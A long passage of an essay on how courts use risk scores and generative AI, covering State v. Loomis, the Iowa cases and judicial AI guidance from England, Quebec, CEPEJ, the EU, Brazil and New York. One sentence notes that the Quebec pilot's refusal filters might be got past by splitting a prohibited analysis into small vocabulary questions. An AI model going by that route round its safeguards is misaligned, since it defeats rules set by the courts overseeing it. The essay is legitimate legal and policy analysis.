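Suppose a judge is sentencing a man for a moderately serious offence. He has a bad record and a steady job. She could justify either probation or two years in prison, and she can't decide between them. Then she sees that his risk score is nine out of ten and chooses prison. If the score had been three, she would have chosen probation.

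Whether the score determined the sentence depends on whether "determine" means being the only reason or making the difference. The score was not the only reason, because the judge also considered the man's record and offence, but it did make the difference. The duty to give independent reasons doesn't settle the question, because she can easily meet it by citing his record and offence, which support prison but would have supported probation almost as well. Independent reasons can justify a sentence without showing why the judge chose it.

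A score can change a sentence without determining it. A letter from the man's employer might have tipped the same judge towards probation, and nobody would say that the employer had decided the case. Evidence that can never change the result is hardly worth considering, which makes Horne's explanation odd. If he really would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, the scores did not inform it in any useful sense. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found that he had given them "little or no weight", which disposed of Loomis's appeal but left undecided the harder case, where a score does change the sentence.

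A better test is whether the judge decided for herself how much weight the score deserved. She might read the answers behind it, notice that most of the defendant's arrests came before he was twenty, and ask how much they reveal about him at forty. If she still thinks the risk is serious and chooses prison, she has used the score as evidence. But if she sees a nine and simply assumes the program is right, the score has determined the sentence, however many other reasons she lists. This test is close to what Abrahamson wanted judges to do, and to South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal asking whether an arbitrator with an assistant had exercised his own judgment. A secret formula makes the test hard to meet, because the judge can't tell how much those early arrests added to the score.

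Read literally, the Wisconsin rule probably forbids what the undecided judge did, because she used the score to decide whether the man went to prison. But the same rule allows her to use a score to help assess whether he could safely remain in the community, and for someone on the border of probation that is nearly the same question. Horne had named the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, and the court upheld his decision because they were not determinative. In practice, her decision is likely to be upheld if she also cites the record and the offence.

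An appeal court could hardly tell whether a score had informed a sentence or determined it. It would notice if a judge mentioned only the score, or admitted leaning towards probation before seeing it. Otherwise the transcript would contain a list of factors much like Horne's, and even that list could be read in more than one way. According to Rosenberg, Wisconsin's Court of Appeals, which sent the case to the state's Supreme Court without deciding it, had concluded from the same remarks that Horne did rely on COMPAS.

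### Do the safeguards work?

A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the written warnings would change little because they tell judges to be sceptical without indicating how sceptical. The warnings mention that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders, but not that the news organisation ProPublica had found a large disparity. In its analysis, COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants who did not reoffend as future criminals at nearly twice the rate for white defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed. The comment also raised the problem of anchoring, in which a first figure influences a later judgment in a way the judge may not notice. Measuring how far scores change sentences requires field studies, but the case itself gives some reason to doubt that the warnings will work. The presentence report already warned against using the scores to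 decide on prison, and the prosecutor and the judge both cited them anyway. A paragraph of cautions is also unlikely to undo judges' training. Horne later remarked, in a passage Rosenberg quotes, that judges "consistently get training" to use COMPAS in choosing between prison and community supervision.

With or without a score, a judge has to predict whether an offender is dangerous. Wisconsin's lawyers argued in reply that evidence-based tools have a better record than intuition (Schimel and Remington, 2016, *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*). Even Thompson agreed that combining professional judgment with actuarial assessment led to the best sentencing decisions, though he wanted a different tool.

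This is a good argument for using a statistical tool, but a weaker argument for using a secret one. A New York study put the accuracy of COMPAS's general reoffending scale at 71%. But Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. If that is right, courts could get much the same help from a short published formula that any defendant could check.

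Loomis's lawyer also objected to reasons given after sentencing. Horne did not say that the scores had made no difference until Loomis challenged them, by which time Horne had an obvious interest in saying so. Even an honest judge can be mistaken about what influenced him. Rosenberg cited *State v. Travis*, a 2013 Wisconsin decision which held that a judge's later denial of relying on inaccurate information does not settle whether he did. In Horne's defence, he had given most of his reasons at the original hearing, before anyone objected. Schimel and Remington list them: a long history of serious offences, little effort to change, a refusal to accept responsibility, and a shooting that could have killed someone. Loomis's lawyer conceded at oral argument that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had not referred to COMPAS. That concession shows that the sentence was reasonable,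 but not that Horne would have chosen it without the scores.

### Later cases in other states

Other courts have mostly considered whether defendants can see and challenge their scores. In *State v Walls* (2017), a case in the Kansas Court of Appeals, a man convicted of making a criminal threat had scored as high risk on a different tool. Unlike in *Loomis*, the score determined part of the sentence, because Kansas law allowed judges to place people in a community corrections programme only if they scored at least moderate risk. Walls's lawyer asked for the full assessment but received only the cover page. The court held that this violated due process and ordered a new sentencing with access to the questions, answers and scores, though not to any proprietary material. This was roughly the access Loomis already had, although the decision is unpublished and doesn't cite *Loomis*.

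An Iowa case is closer to the situation of an undecided judge. Montez Guise kicked down his ex-girlfriend's door in breach of a no-contact order and pleaded guilty to burglary. Under the plea agreement, the prosecutor recommended a suspended sentence with probation. The presentence report contained one sentence about a risk assessment tool, the Iowa Risk Revised, which indicated that he needed intensive supervision. The judge rejected the recommendation and sent him to prison for up to ten years, citing his criminal history, his earlier failures on probation and parole, a new arrest and, finally, his risk level. Those remarks don't show whether he would have got probation without the risk assessment.

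Iowa's intermediate appeal court overturned Guise's sentence because no legislation authorised using the tool in sentencing. The Iowa Supreme Court restored the sentence in December 2018, in *State of Iowa vs. Montez Javon Lamont Guise* (2018), because Guise's lawyer had not objected at the time. The court avoided the due process question in two other cases that week for similar reasons, according to the American Judges Association's *Iowa Supreme Court Rules (or Doesn’t) on Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (2018).

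Justice Brent Appel agreed that Guise had objected too late, but argued that a defendant must have an adequate opportunity to challenge a risk score. He noted that defendants usually get the presentence report only a few days before the hearing, while finding an expert to challenge the statistics takes weeks, a problem the Wisconsin opinion had not addressed. A defendant in jail who hopes for probation would have to stay there longer to contest the score, so many would reasonably choose not to.

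Iowa's judges have since had fairly wide freedom to use these tools. Justia's *State v. Headley* summarises a 2019 ruling in which the state's supreme court let judges consider risk assessments "on their face" when they appear in the presentence report, again without deciding the due process claim. The Iowa Court of Appeals (2020) followed that ruling and also quoted an Iowa rule that any improper consideration, even a secondary one, requires a new sentence. Under this approach, a court doesn't have to measure how much a score influenced the judge, because any use of an improper score requires a new sentence and the judge decides how much weight to give a proper one.

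In *State of Iowa v. Demetrias Alan Martin*, a later case that went to the Iowa Supreme Court in September 2023, the defendant argued that the Iowa Risk Revised was not the "validated" assessment that a statute on robbery sentences required. He did not get a new hearing, according to Midpage's *State of Iowa v. Demetrias*. The US Supreme Court does not appear to have taken up the constitutional question by late 2026, so the line between informing a sentence and determining it remains mostly a matter of state law.

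### From a score to a written answer

Some of *Loomis* applies readily to generative AI. A judge who consults a language model about a sentence can treat its answer as one factor, learn its weaknesses and let both parties respond to it. But in *Loomis*, both sides saw the same three COMPAS scores before the hearing, and Horne couldn't change them by rephrasing a question. A chatbot's answer can change with the wording of the question, as Colombia's Constitutional Court found when it tried ChatGPT, and the parties may never learn that the judge asked. Putting the exchange in the record would solve part of this problem.

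Researchers can also test a risk score by checking who later reoffends, but no later event can show whether a chatbot's output that a man deserves prison was right or wrong.

Language models weaken the duty to give independent reasons most. COMPAS presented its scores as a bar chart, which can't explain a sentence, so when Horne cited the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's failures on supervision, an appeal court could be fairly sure that those reasons had not come from COMPAS. A language model given the same presentence report can recommend prison and also write several paragraphs about the crime, the record and the need to protect the public. A judge who adopted those paragraphs would appear to have fully met the *Loomis* requirement without having thought of any of the reasons herself. To show that her reasons were independent, she would need a record made before she consulted the model,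 such as a dated note of her provisional sentence and her grounds for it.

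## How guidance documents state the line

In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could look back at a finished sentence and ask what part a risk score had played in it. A judge who consults court guidance usually hasn't done anything yet and wants to know whether a particular request is allowed. Suppose the judge in the roof case has the written submissions from both sides and is thinking of giving an AI tool one of these instructions:

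1. List each party's arguments.
2. List the arguments that the other side did not answer.
3. Rank the arguments by strength.

Few judges would hesitate over the first or the third. The second is harder, and the answer depends on whether the guidance limits tasks, effects, functions, risks or tools.

### Lists of tasks

In its guidance for England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary considers AI potentially useful for summarising large bodies of text, suggesting topics for presentations and doing administrative work, such as writing emails and transcribing meetings. It does not recommend AI for legal research or legal analysis.

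A task-based limit like this is quick to use, because a judge who wants a summary can find the word "summarising" in the guidance. But whether a task is allowed then depends heavily on how it is labelled. Ranking the arguments in the roof case is legal analysis on any ordinary reading. Asking which arguments went unanswered could be summarising two documents or starting to analyse them, and the guidance has no rule for deciding which.

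The lists give only examples, and they leave out much of what is contested, including translation, the drafting of judgments and the credibility of witnesses. Elsewhere the guidance tells judges always to read the underlying documents, because AI cannot replace "direct judicial engagement with evidence". But the October 2025 text never states that AI may not decide a case, presumably because the senior judges who issued it thought this was obvious to their colleagues.

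The guidance discourages two tasks because of the quality of the output. AI is a poor way to find new information that the judge cannot verify, though it may remind a judge of a case the judge would recognise. The guidance discourages using AI for analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That judgment covers only the public products available in 2025, not private tools, although in April the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) had used an earlier version of the same guidance to introduce Microsoft's Copilot Chat. If a judge found that Copilot analysed the chimney evidence convincingly, this objection would not apply, and the judge would need some other reason not to ask it.

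The Law Society of Ireland's *Guidelines set out AI 'red flags' for judges* quotes similar guidance for Irish judges. Public tools may help with speeches and routine tasks, but the guidance does not recommend them for "core judicial work", which again includes unverifiable research and legal analysis.

### Quebec's effect test

The four Quebec courts that issued joint guidelines chose a different kind of rule. Quebec's courts' *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, dated 31 August 2026, does contain a list of uses that the courts do not recommend, including substantive legal reasoning and the drafting of analytical reasons. But section 4.3 adds a test that doesn't depend on what anyone calls the task. A judge must not use generative AI if the use has the purpose or the effect of:

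- determining the legal outcome;
- assessing credibility or interpreting disputed facts;
- interpreting the relevance of the facts;
- formulating the reasons for a decision.

A judge who asks a chatbot whether the builder is more believable than the homeowner fails this test because of the question's purpose, even if the judge ignores the answer. Another judge might ask for a neutral account of the leak and get one that says the water came in at the chimney. If that statement goes into the judgment's facts section, the AI has interpreted a disputed fact, whatever the judge intended. The effect test therefore stops a judge from getting an analysis by asking for a summary. Its weakness is that a judge can't know the effect of an answer before reading it, and afterwards can only discard it and try not to be influenced.

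The item on relevance applies most broadly, because shortening a document almost always involves judging what matters. Quebec's courts address this by distinguishing descriptive selection from normative selection. An AI tool may help with descriptive selection, which means restating what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way the judge can check against the source. Normative selection, which means choosing what is relevant, decisive or credible, is for the judge alone.

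Within those limits, judges may consider AI for five kinds of work:

- correcting, rephrasing or translating their own texts, except draft judgments;
- administrative tasks with no link to judicial reasoning;
- a chronology of facts the judge has already identified;
- a strictly descriptive summary;
- finding information in a closed source, meaning a document the judge supplies and not the open web.

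An annex turns the guidelines into eight steps for a judge who is planning a use:

1. Does the task concern, directly or indirectly, legal reasoning, the evidence, the outcome or the analytical reasons?
2. Is the AI only a secondary aid, and not a source of authority, reasoning or decision?
3. Does the request stay within language work, a chronology of identified facts, a descriptive summary or a search of a closed source?
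4. Do the instructions ask the AI to interpret facts, select what is relevant, draw conclusions, assess credibility or consistency, or steer the reasoning?
5. Does the data include draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information? Has the judge checked any documents that came from the parties?
6. Can the judge verify all the output, explain how it was used and reject any suggestion without having to justify that?
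7. Did the judge analyse the case before consulting the AI, avoid using its output as a first draft of the analysis, and keep a trace of that earlier work?
8. Would the use stand up to an explanation to a colleague, a review by the institution and possible disclosure to the public?

The courts advise against a use if the answer at any step is wrong or uncertain. They describe the grid as having no normative force, and a judge may adapt or ignore it. This is slightly odd, because the grid is stricter than the guidelines it accompanies. The guidelines' general principle covers activities directly connected to the power to decide, while the grid's first step also includes indirect connections.

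The fifth step would stop most uses at present, because the courts note that very little material about a deliberation falls outside the protected categories. For the chronology, the guidelines require the judge to have already identified the facts of the roof case. Those facts are in notes on a pending case, which the confidentiality section advises against giving to an AI tool. A summary of the surveyor's testimony has a similar problem, because the courts advise against submitting recordings until they have evaluated a tool for that purpose. Until Quebec judges have a secure tool, the confidentiality rules exclude much of what the rules on tasks allow.

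### Reserved functions

Other documents start from the judicial function and reserve it for the judge. *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), written for the Canadian Judicial Council, states this rule in the heading of its preamble, "No delegation of judicial decision-making". Sheehan later quoted the guidelines when he annulled the arbitrator's award. The Council (2024) described their aim as a "principled framework" for understanding how far AI tools can support the judicial role.

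A principle leaves individual courts to work out the details, and many haven't. Eleven courts told Canadian Lawyer that the Council's guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. Only three had rules on how law clerks may use it. A ban on delegating the decision gives little guidance to clerks, who don't make the decision but need to know whether a chatbot may write the first draft of a memo.

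The Supreme Court of NSW's *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, which apply to every court in the state, are more specific. They reserve for judges the formulation of reasons and the assessment or analysis of evidence leading up to it. Under the guidelines, judges should not put any part of a draft judgment into a generative AI program, even for proofreading.

In July 2025, the High Court of Kerala issued a policy for the trial courts it supervises. It bars judges in those courts from using AI to reach any finding, relief, order or judgment under any circumstances, and a breach can lead to disciplinary action. Few other guidance documents both restrict AI's role in judicial decisions and set a penalty.

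A rule against delegation still allows a judge to take advice from AI. If the judge in the roof case asks an AI tool to rank the arguments, disagrees with half of the ranking and then decides the case, the judge has not delegated the decision but has still asked the tool a question that the law leaves to the judge. The New South Wales wording comes closer to covering this, since ranking arguments about the leak would usually require analysing the evidence.

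### Risk classes

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and places its main duties on the companies that supply them and the organisations that use them. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Annex III lists high-risk systems, which are legal but must meet strict requirements, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Point 8 of that annex covers systems meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. These requirements were to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

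Under Recital 61, which explains the classification, AI may support a judge's power to decide but should not replace it. The recital excludes purely ancillary administrative work, such as anonymising judgments or communication between staff, from the high-risk class. Article 6(3) creates a wider exception for systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. It covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

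"Materially influencing the outcome" resembles Quebec's effect test, but here the supplier applies it, before any judge uses the system, and the classification depends on the purpose the supplier intends. A product marketed to courts for legal research is therefore high-risk in most cases. The same language model in a general-purpose chatbot probably isn't, even though a judge could type the same question into both. The Act improves the tools that courts buy but gives almost no guidance to a judge using a public chatbot.

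Brazil's CNJ, which regulates the country's courts, used a similar structure in its Resolution 615 of March 2025. The resolution classes systems as high-risk if they weigh evidence or form conclusive judgments about how the law applies to particular facts, and it requires regular audits and monitoring of them. Transcription is low-risk, as is producing supporting text for judicial decisions if the judge gives the instructions and supervises the final version. The documents disagree on substance here, because Quebec and New South Wales tell judges not to let AI write reasons at all.

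CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) combine risk with timing. CEPEJ, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, is a Council of Europe body whose guidelines do not bind courts. It addresses them mainly to the authorities that run court systems, and proposes introducing AI in stages, each after an evaluation of the one before:

- First come basic functions such as extracting names, dates and amounts from documents, and possibly transcribing recorded hearings.
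- In the second phase, AI could write minutes of hearings, help draft routine orders and compare claims with defences to identify the disputed issues.
- In the third, it could suggest relevant case law, summarise appeals and, in highly standardised procedures, propose drafts that incorporate the precedents.

The guidelines also limit AI by type of case, unlike most of the other documents. CEPEJ suggests pilots in payment orders, small claims and standard administrative fines, where all the evidence is on paper. Cases that involve children, fundamental rights or imprisonment require full human intervention, with AI limited to technical support. The roof case might fall just outside the categories suggested for pilots, because the judge has to hear witnesses. This division makes sense because errors in a draft are usually easy to notice and correct in an undisputed debt case, but may not be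 in a case about where a child should live.

Even so, CEPEJ says that AI should not take over decision-making, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence, much the same functions that the Canadian guidance reserves. It is less clear how this fits with AI drafts that incorporate case law, since such a draft must contain at least some legal reasoning. CEPEJ's answer is that a person analyses the case and approves every output. So far, courts have seldom tested the limit. In an October 2025 survey that 33 of 43 member states answered, 46% reported generative AI in their courts, mostly for summaries and editing, and none reported using it for numerical estimates of legal outcomes.

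CEPEJ also recommends that procedural law determine when a system runs, so that judges don't have to activate it. A comparison of claim and defence could then be in the file before the judge opens it. The Quebec grid would be of little use to that judge, because the judge has made no request and written no instructions. The judge could still ignore the output, because CEPEJ insists that the output never binds and that judges need not explain why they depart from it.

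### Approved tools

The New York State Unified Court System's *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is mainly about products. It requires judges and staff to use only generative AI products on an official list and to complete a training course first. The list includes Copilot Chat and ChatGPT, but only the free version of ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT runs on a public model, nobody may upload a document filed in any court to it, even if the document is already public. More than 200 judges and employees tested Copilot Chat, according to the *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) from the court system's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The committee suggested that ChatGPT's place on the list could be reconsidered once everyone has Copilot.

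A list of products is easy to follow and enforce, but it doesn't show where assistance ends. The policy acknowledges that approval means a product is "safe to use from a technological standpoint", and that the product may still be wrong for a particular task. The New York State Unified Court System considers general-purpose AI programs, including private models such as Copilot, unsuitable for legal research and writing, but says that summaries may be among AI's most valuable uses.

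England and Wales added an approval rule in October 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary addressed its Position Statement to the senior judges and officials who decide which AI tools to adopt, and described it as complementing the guidance for individual judges. Scottish Legal News' *England* summarises the statement as saying that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion. The 2025 guidance has no such express rule. Rose (2026), in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, quotes the statement's requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work".

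Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, provide business-grade data protection and have web access disabled. Disabling web access protects data but also limits the tasks a tool can do. A model without it can summarise documents a judge provides, but can't look up last month's appeal ruling. The 2025 English guidance still advises judges to disable the chat history in public chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the newer English statement appears to rule out using ChatGPT for any judicial work.

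In a pilot that began in autumn 2025, the Superior Court of Québec built its limits on AI use into the software. Its chatbots help with language, translation, technical questions and finding references in legislation and internal documents. They automatically decline to write any part of a judgment, interpret a text, summarise a large document or give a legal opinion. Judges using them don't have to remember the rules, but the software can only refuse requests it recognises as prohibited, so a long analysis broken into small questions about vocabulary might get through.

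The August 2026 guidelines do not take this project into account. In them, Quebec's courts cite the lack of a specialised, authorised AI tool available to them as a reason for caution. Yet judges of the Superior Court had already used such tools in the pilot, and their chief justice, Marie-Anne Paquette, signed the guidelines.

The two can be reconciled, because the preamble refers to secure tools deployed "in the environment of each court" (in translation), which doesn't describe an experiment with volunteers in one court out of four. The pilot may also have ended by then. But a later passage states flatly that no tool developed and authorised to support the courts' work exists, and a judge who took part in the pilot could reasonably wonder whether those chatbots had been authorised. In practice, the joint guidelines are written for judges who have only public tools, and the courts will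 probably have to revise several passages when that changes.

### Five documents compared

The table uses five terms. "Permitted" means the document accepts the task, subject to its usual duty to check the output. "Conditional" means it adds a further condition. "Discouraged" covers wording such as "not recommended" and "not suitable". "Forbidden" covers wording that rules a use out, whatever its legal force. "Silent" means the document doesn't address the task.

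| Task | Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025 guidance | Quebec's courts, 2026 | Superior Court of Québec, 2025 pilot | New York State Unified Court System, 2025 | CEPEJ, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Permitted for meetings; silent on hearings | Discouraged until the courts evaluate a tool | Silent | Silent | Conditional |
| Translation | Silent | Conditional: the judge's own texts, not draft judgments | Permitted | Conditional: approved tool | Silent |
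| Summary | Conditional: the judge must also read the originals | Conditional: strictly descriptive | Forbidden for large texts | Conditional: filed documents only in a private tool | Conditional |
| Legal research | Discouraged, except as a reminder | Conditional: only within a supplied document | Permitted for finding references | Discouraged with general-purpose tools; permitted on legal platforms | Conditional |
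| Routine text | Permitted for emails and memos; silent on orders | Conditional: descriptive passages | Forbidden in judgments | Permitted for letters and memos; discouraged for legal writing | Conditional |
| Reasons | Discouraged, as legal analysis | Forbidden | Forbidden | Discouraged, as legal writing | Conditional: drafts in standardised cases |
| Weighing evidence | Forbidden as a substitute for the judge | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, as part of deciding | Forbidden |
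| Outcome | Silent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The last two rows show close agreement. The only gap is that the English guidance did not cover outcomes, which the Position Statement has since addressed. The documents differ most in the middle rows, partly because they consider different tools. The English advice that AI is poor at legal research was about public chatbots. It is compatible with CEPEJ's preference for systems built for courts, which are connected to official databases and can check citations automatically.

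The disagreement about summaries is more substantial. The English guidance lists summarising large bodies of text first among its examples of useful tasks, while the Québec chatbots will not summarise. The documents also disagree about drafting, and better technology wouldn't resolve this. The Québec effect test applies to every tool, so even a perfectly secure and accurate system would still not be allowed to write reasons. CEPEJ would allow such a system to propose reasons in a routine debt case.

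### The three requests

We can isolate the effect of the rules on tasks by assuming that the judge in the roof case has an approved private tool and that confidentiality isn't a problem.

The first request, for a list of each party's arguments, is acceptable almost everywhere. In England it counts as a summary, and the judge still has to read the submissions. In Quebec it counts as descriptive selection, because the judge can check each entry against a page the builder or homeowner wrote. A Canadian or New York judge who asked for the list would not be delegating a decision. Only the Superior Court's chatbots might refuse the request, if the submissions were long.

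The second request adds just a few words. Suppose the homeowner wrote that the builder had left a gap in the metal strip around the chimney. The builder's submissions don't mention the strip, but they state that all the work met the usual standard. Whether he has answered her depends on how specific an answer needs to be, which is partly a legal question. Many courts treat a party who fails to deny an allegation as having admitted it, so an AI tool that puts the gap on its list of unanswered arguments comes close to finding that the gap existed.

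The English task list doesn't distinguish this request from an ordinary summary. The request probably fails the Quebec test, because the judge would be asking the tool to interpret what the builder meant and which of his statements are relevant to the chimney. The Quebec grid also advises against any use where the judge is uncertain. By contrast, CEPEJ recommends almost exactly this use. Its guidelines describe documents that match the defendant's response to each of the claimant's arguments, where a blank beside an argument means the defendant did not answer it.

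The judge could avoid most of this difficulty by instead asking the tool to quote, beside each of the homeowner's arguments, every passage in the builder's submissions that mentions the same part of the roof or the quality of the work in general. The general statement about the usual standard would then appear next to the allegation about the chimney, and the judge would decide whether it answered the allegation. Choosing the passages still takes some judgment, but the judge can check the choice by reading the submissions.

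All the documents suggest that the third request, to rank the arguments by strength, is wrong, but not all of them clearly forbid it. Quebec does, because such a ranking evaluates the evidence and points towards the outcome. The English guidance discourages it as legal analysis on the ground that public chatbots do this badly, but that objection doesn't apply to a private tool that does it well. The Position Statement prohibits AI from displacing the judge's reasoning, but a judge who had already ranked the arguments and wanted a comparison could say that the AI had displaced nothing. New York requires that AI tools are never "actually engaged in the decision-making tasks" that belong to the judge. This probably covers a ranking, though a judge could argue that advice about a decision is not part of making it.

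Rules that use verbs such as "replace", "displace" and "delegate" govern what the judge does with the answer, so a judge can ask almost anything and still comply by thinking independently afterwards. The Quebec test also applies to what the judge asks for, so it can rule out a question before the answer has had any influence. This stricter approach prevents judges from having a machine test a view they have already formed. Whether that restriction is justified depends on how well judges can resist an answer once they have seen it.

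### "Not recommended" and "must not"

The English and Quebec documents both describe certain uses of AI as "not recommended", but with different meanings. In England, the phrase warns that the tool does the job badly. In Quebec, it mostly covers parts of the judicial function, which a judge may not delegate whatever the guidelines advise. Section 4.3 of the Quebec guidelines instead states that a judge must not use AI in these ways, although the preamble calls the whole document a set of recommendations. A Quebec judge who let a chatbot write the reasons would therefore breach the non-delegation principle rather than a rule created by the guidelines, which would be good evidence of what that principle requires.

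Chief justices have a reason to write this way, since judicial independence also protects a judge from other judges.

The eight mandatory rules in New York's AI policy, set out in its section on requirements and restrictions, cover approved products, training, confidential data, filed documents, the review of output, software installation and personal use. None forbids a judicial task. The ban on delegating decisions appears earlier, among the guiding principles, and gets its force from the state's existing rules on judicial conduct. A New York judge who uses an unapproved chatbot to polish a letter to a court supplier has therefore clearly broken the AI policy, while one who asks Copilot Chat which side should win the roof case, and then checks the answer for accuracy and bias, has broken none of its mandatory rules. A complaints body would have to show that the second judge had let Copilot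 make the decision.

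## Summaries, chronologies and translations of what the parties said

Most court guidance lets judges use AI to summarise documents, but summarising is probably closer to judging than any other permitted use. Cutting a forty-page witness statement to one page requires choosing what matters in the case, and a judge makes the same kind of choice when finding the facts. If a judge reads only an AI summary of the evidence, whatever the summary omits can't affect the decision, even though no person has decided that it was irrelevant.

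Judges have always worked from other people's summaries, above all the lawyers' written submissions. But each side knows that its opponent will point out any omissions. The parties can't do this for a summary that a judge requests in private, because they never see it.

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), Christopher McNall, an English tax judge in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), disclosed that he had used Copilot. He had to decide which documents the tax authority should hand over to a group of taxpayers, in a dispute worth about £15 million. He treated Copilot's summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He thought the matter suited AI because the parties' positions were entirely in their written submissions. He had heard no evidence and did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. A missing argument would also have been fairly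 easy to notice, because there were only five main documents and each after the first was one side's reply to the other. Witness evidence is harder to summarise because its value can depend on a detail that looks trivial.

### Two accurate summaries of one statement

Suppose the builder relies on this statement from a neighbour:

> I live opposite the house. On 14 November I saw a man fitting a satellite dish to the new roof. I watched him from my kitchen window for most of the afternoon. He walked on the tiles and put his weight on the ones beside the chimney. I heard about the leak a week later. I am sure of the date because I came home from my sister's that day, at about six in the evening.

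The neighbour contradicts herself. If she got home at six, she can't have spent the afternoon at her kitchen window. She may have confused two days, or she may be repeating what the builder told her. The judge asks an AI tool for a summary and gets this:

> The neighbour saw a man fitting a satellite dish on 14 November. She watched from her kitchen window for most of the afternoon. He walked on the new tiles and put his weight on those beside the chimney. She is sure of the date because she came home from her sister's at about six that evening.

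A second summary could be identical except that it stops after the third sentence. Both would be accurate. A careful judge who read the first would notice the problem and ask the neighbour about it at the hearing. A judge who read only the second would think the builder had an independent eyewitness who saw the installer lean on the tiles where the water came in, and the homeowner's case would look much weaker. The missing sentence only explained how the neighbour remembered the date, so a good human editor might have cut it too.

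Under Quebec's distinction between descriptive and normative selection, every sentence of the second summary counts as descriptive, because the judge can check it against the statement. Its omissions can still be normative, because a tool that drops a sentence as unimportant has in effect treated it as irrelevant, and relevance is for the judge to decide.

The distinction works well against additions. If the tool had called the neighbour a convincing witness, or written that the installer "damaged" the tiles, the judge could see that those words were not in the statement and delete them. The distinction works badly against omissions, and so does the usual check of comparing each line of the summary with the statement. That check will catch false sentences, but the judge has to read the whole statement to find what the summary left out.

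Judges can reduce the problem by specifying what a summary must keep. For example, they can ask the tool to shorten each numbered paragraph to one sentence and keep every date, time and place. This leaves the tool little room to decide what matters, whereas asking for "the key points" leaves that decision to the tool.

### The duty to read the originals

To guard against omissions in AI summaries, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary requires judges in England and Wales always to read the underlying documents. A large commercial case can produce tens of thousands of pages, and judges normally read the ones the lawyers direct them to, so the sensible interpretation is that a judge may not use a summary in place of a document they would otherwise have had to read.

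The Supreme Court of Victoria's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026) sets a more flexible rule. The court's judges may use approved AI tools to produce summaries and chronologies from case materials, but not as a substitute for reading or listening to the evidence and submissions "when that is called for in judicial decision-making". A judge deciding whether to postpone a hearing presumably needs to read much less than one deciding who caused the leak.

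This duty is older than AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* traces it to cases such as *R v Cesan*, in which the trial judge had repeatedly fallen asleep. Chief Justice French held that when a court appears not to attend to the evidence and arguments, a fair observer would ordinarily conclude that it is not following the judicial process. A judge who reads only a summary also misses much of the evidence.

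In Quebec, judges must check every AI summary against their own notes, the recording, the transcript or the original document. The courts acknowledge that this checking may cancel out the time saved.

New South Wales comes closest to banning AI summaries. The Supreme Court of NSW guidelines reserve the analysis of evidence for judges and do not mention summaries. If choosing what to keep from a witness's statement counts as analysis, as a cautious judge would assume, a judge preparing a judgment may not ask AI to summarise it. Victoria's Information Commissioner wanted a wider prohibition on using AI "for providing material to be used in arriving at a decision", which would have ruled out every AI summary of evidence. The Victorian Law Reform Commission instead counted summaries and chronologies as support for the judge. It recommended that guidelines not list permitted uses because the list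 would soon be out of date, but the Supreme Court of Victoria included a short one.

A summary can still help a judge who has to read everything. After the hearing, it can serve as an index to evidence the judge already knows, and the judge is likely to notice if something important is missing. Before the hearing, it can help the judge understand the case more quickly, which is the benefit Lord Justice Birss has described. But the judge then reads the originals with the summary's emphasis already in mind, and anchoring may make omissions harder to notice.

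### Should AI look for inconsistencies?

Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make law and policy easier to use, considers Quebec's distinction unworkable. He agrees that judges should not use AI to weigh evidence or decide cases. But he objects in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that a summary which makes no judgment about what matters "ignores AI's strength, which is pointing out inconsistencies". For example, a language model asked to look for contradictions would very probably find the one involving the neighbour's statement within seconds, and in a file of thirty statements it might find several that a tired judge would miss. Yet Quebec's optional grid advises against this request, because its fourth step excludes instructions to assess credibility or consistency.

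Judges can still get much of the benefit from a request the guidelines allow. To spot an inconsistency, someone has to gather the passages on the same subject and then decide that they conflict. Only the second step is a judgment about the evidence. Quebec's judges may use AI to find information in a document they supply, so the judge could ask it to quote every passage in which the neighbour gives a time or says where she was. The passages about the afternoon at the window and the return at six would appear next to each other, and the judge would hardly need help to see the conflict.

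This doesn't fully answer Shniger, because the judge has to know what to search for, and the most valuable contradictions are often ones nobody suspected. If the builder mentions in passing that he left his ladder against the chimney, and the installer says he found no ladder there, a judge searching for times and places might not find both remarks.

Judges also have reasons to be wary of a machine's list of inconsistencies. Honest witnesses often contradict themselves, and a statement that is long or taken through an interpreter will usually contain more contradictions than a short one. A list with eleven entries for the homeowner and two for the builder could look like a finding about who is more believable, when the homeowner merely wrote more. In common-law trials, exposing contradictions is also mainly the other side's job. If the judge finds a contradiction without the parties' help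 and relies on it in the judgment, the neighbour has no chance to explain that she actually visited her sister the day before.

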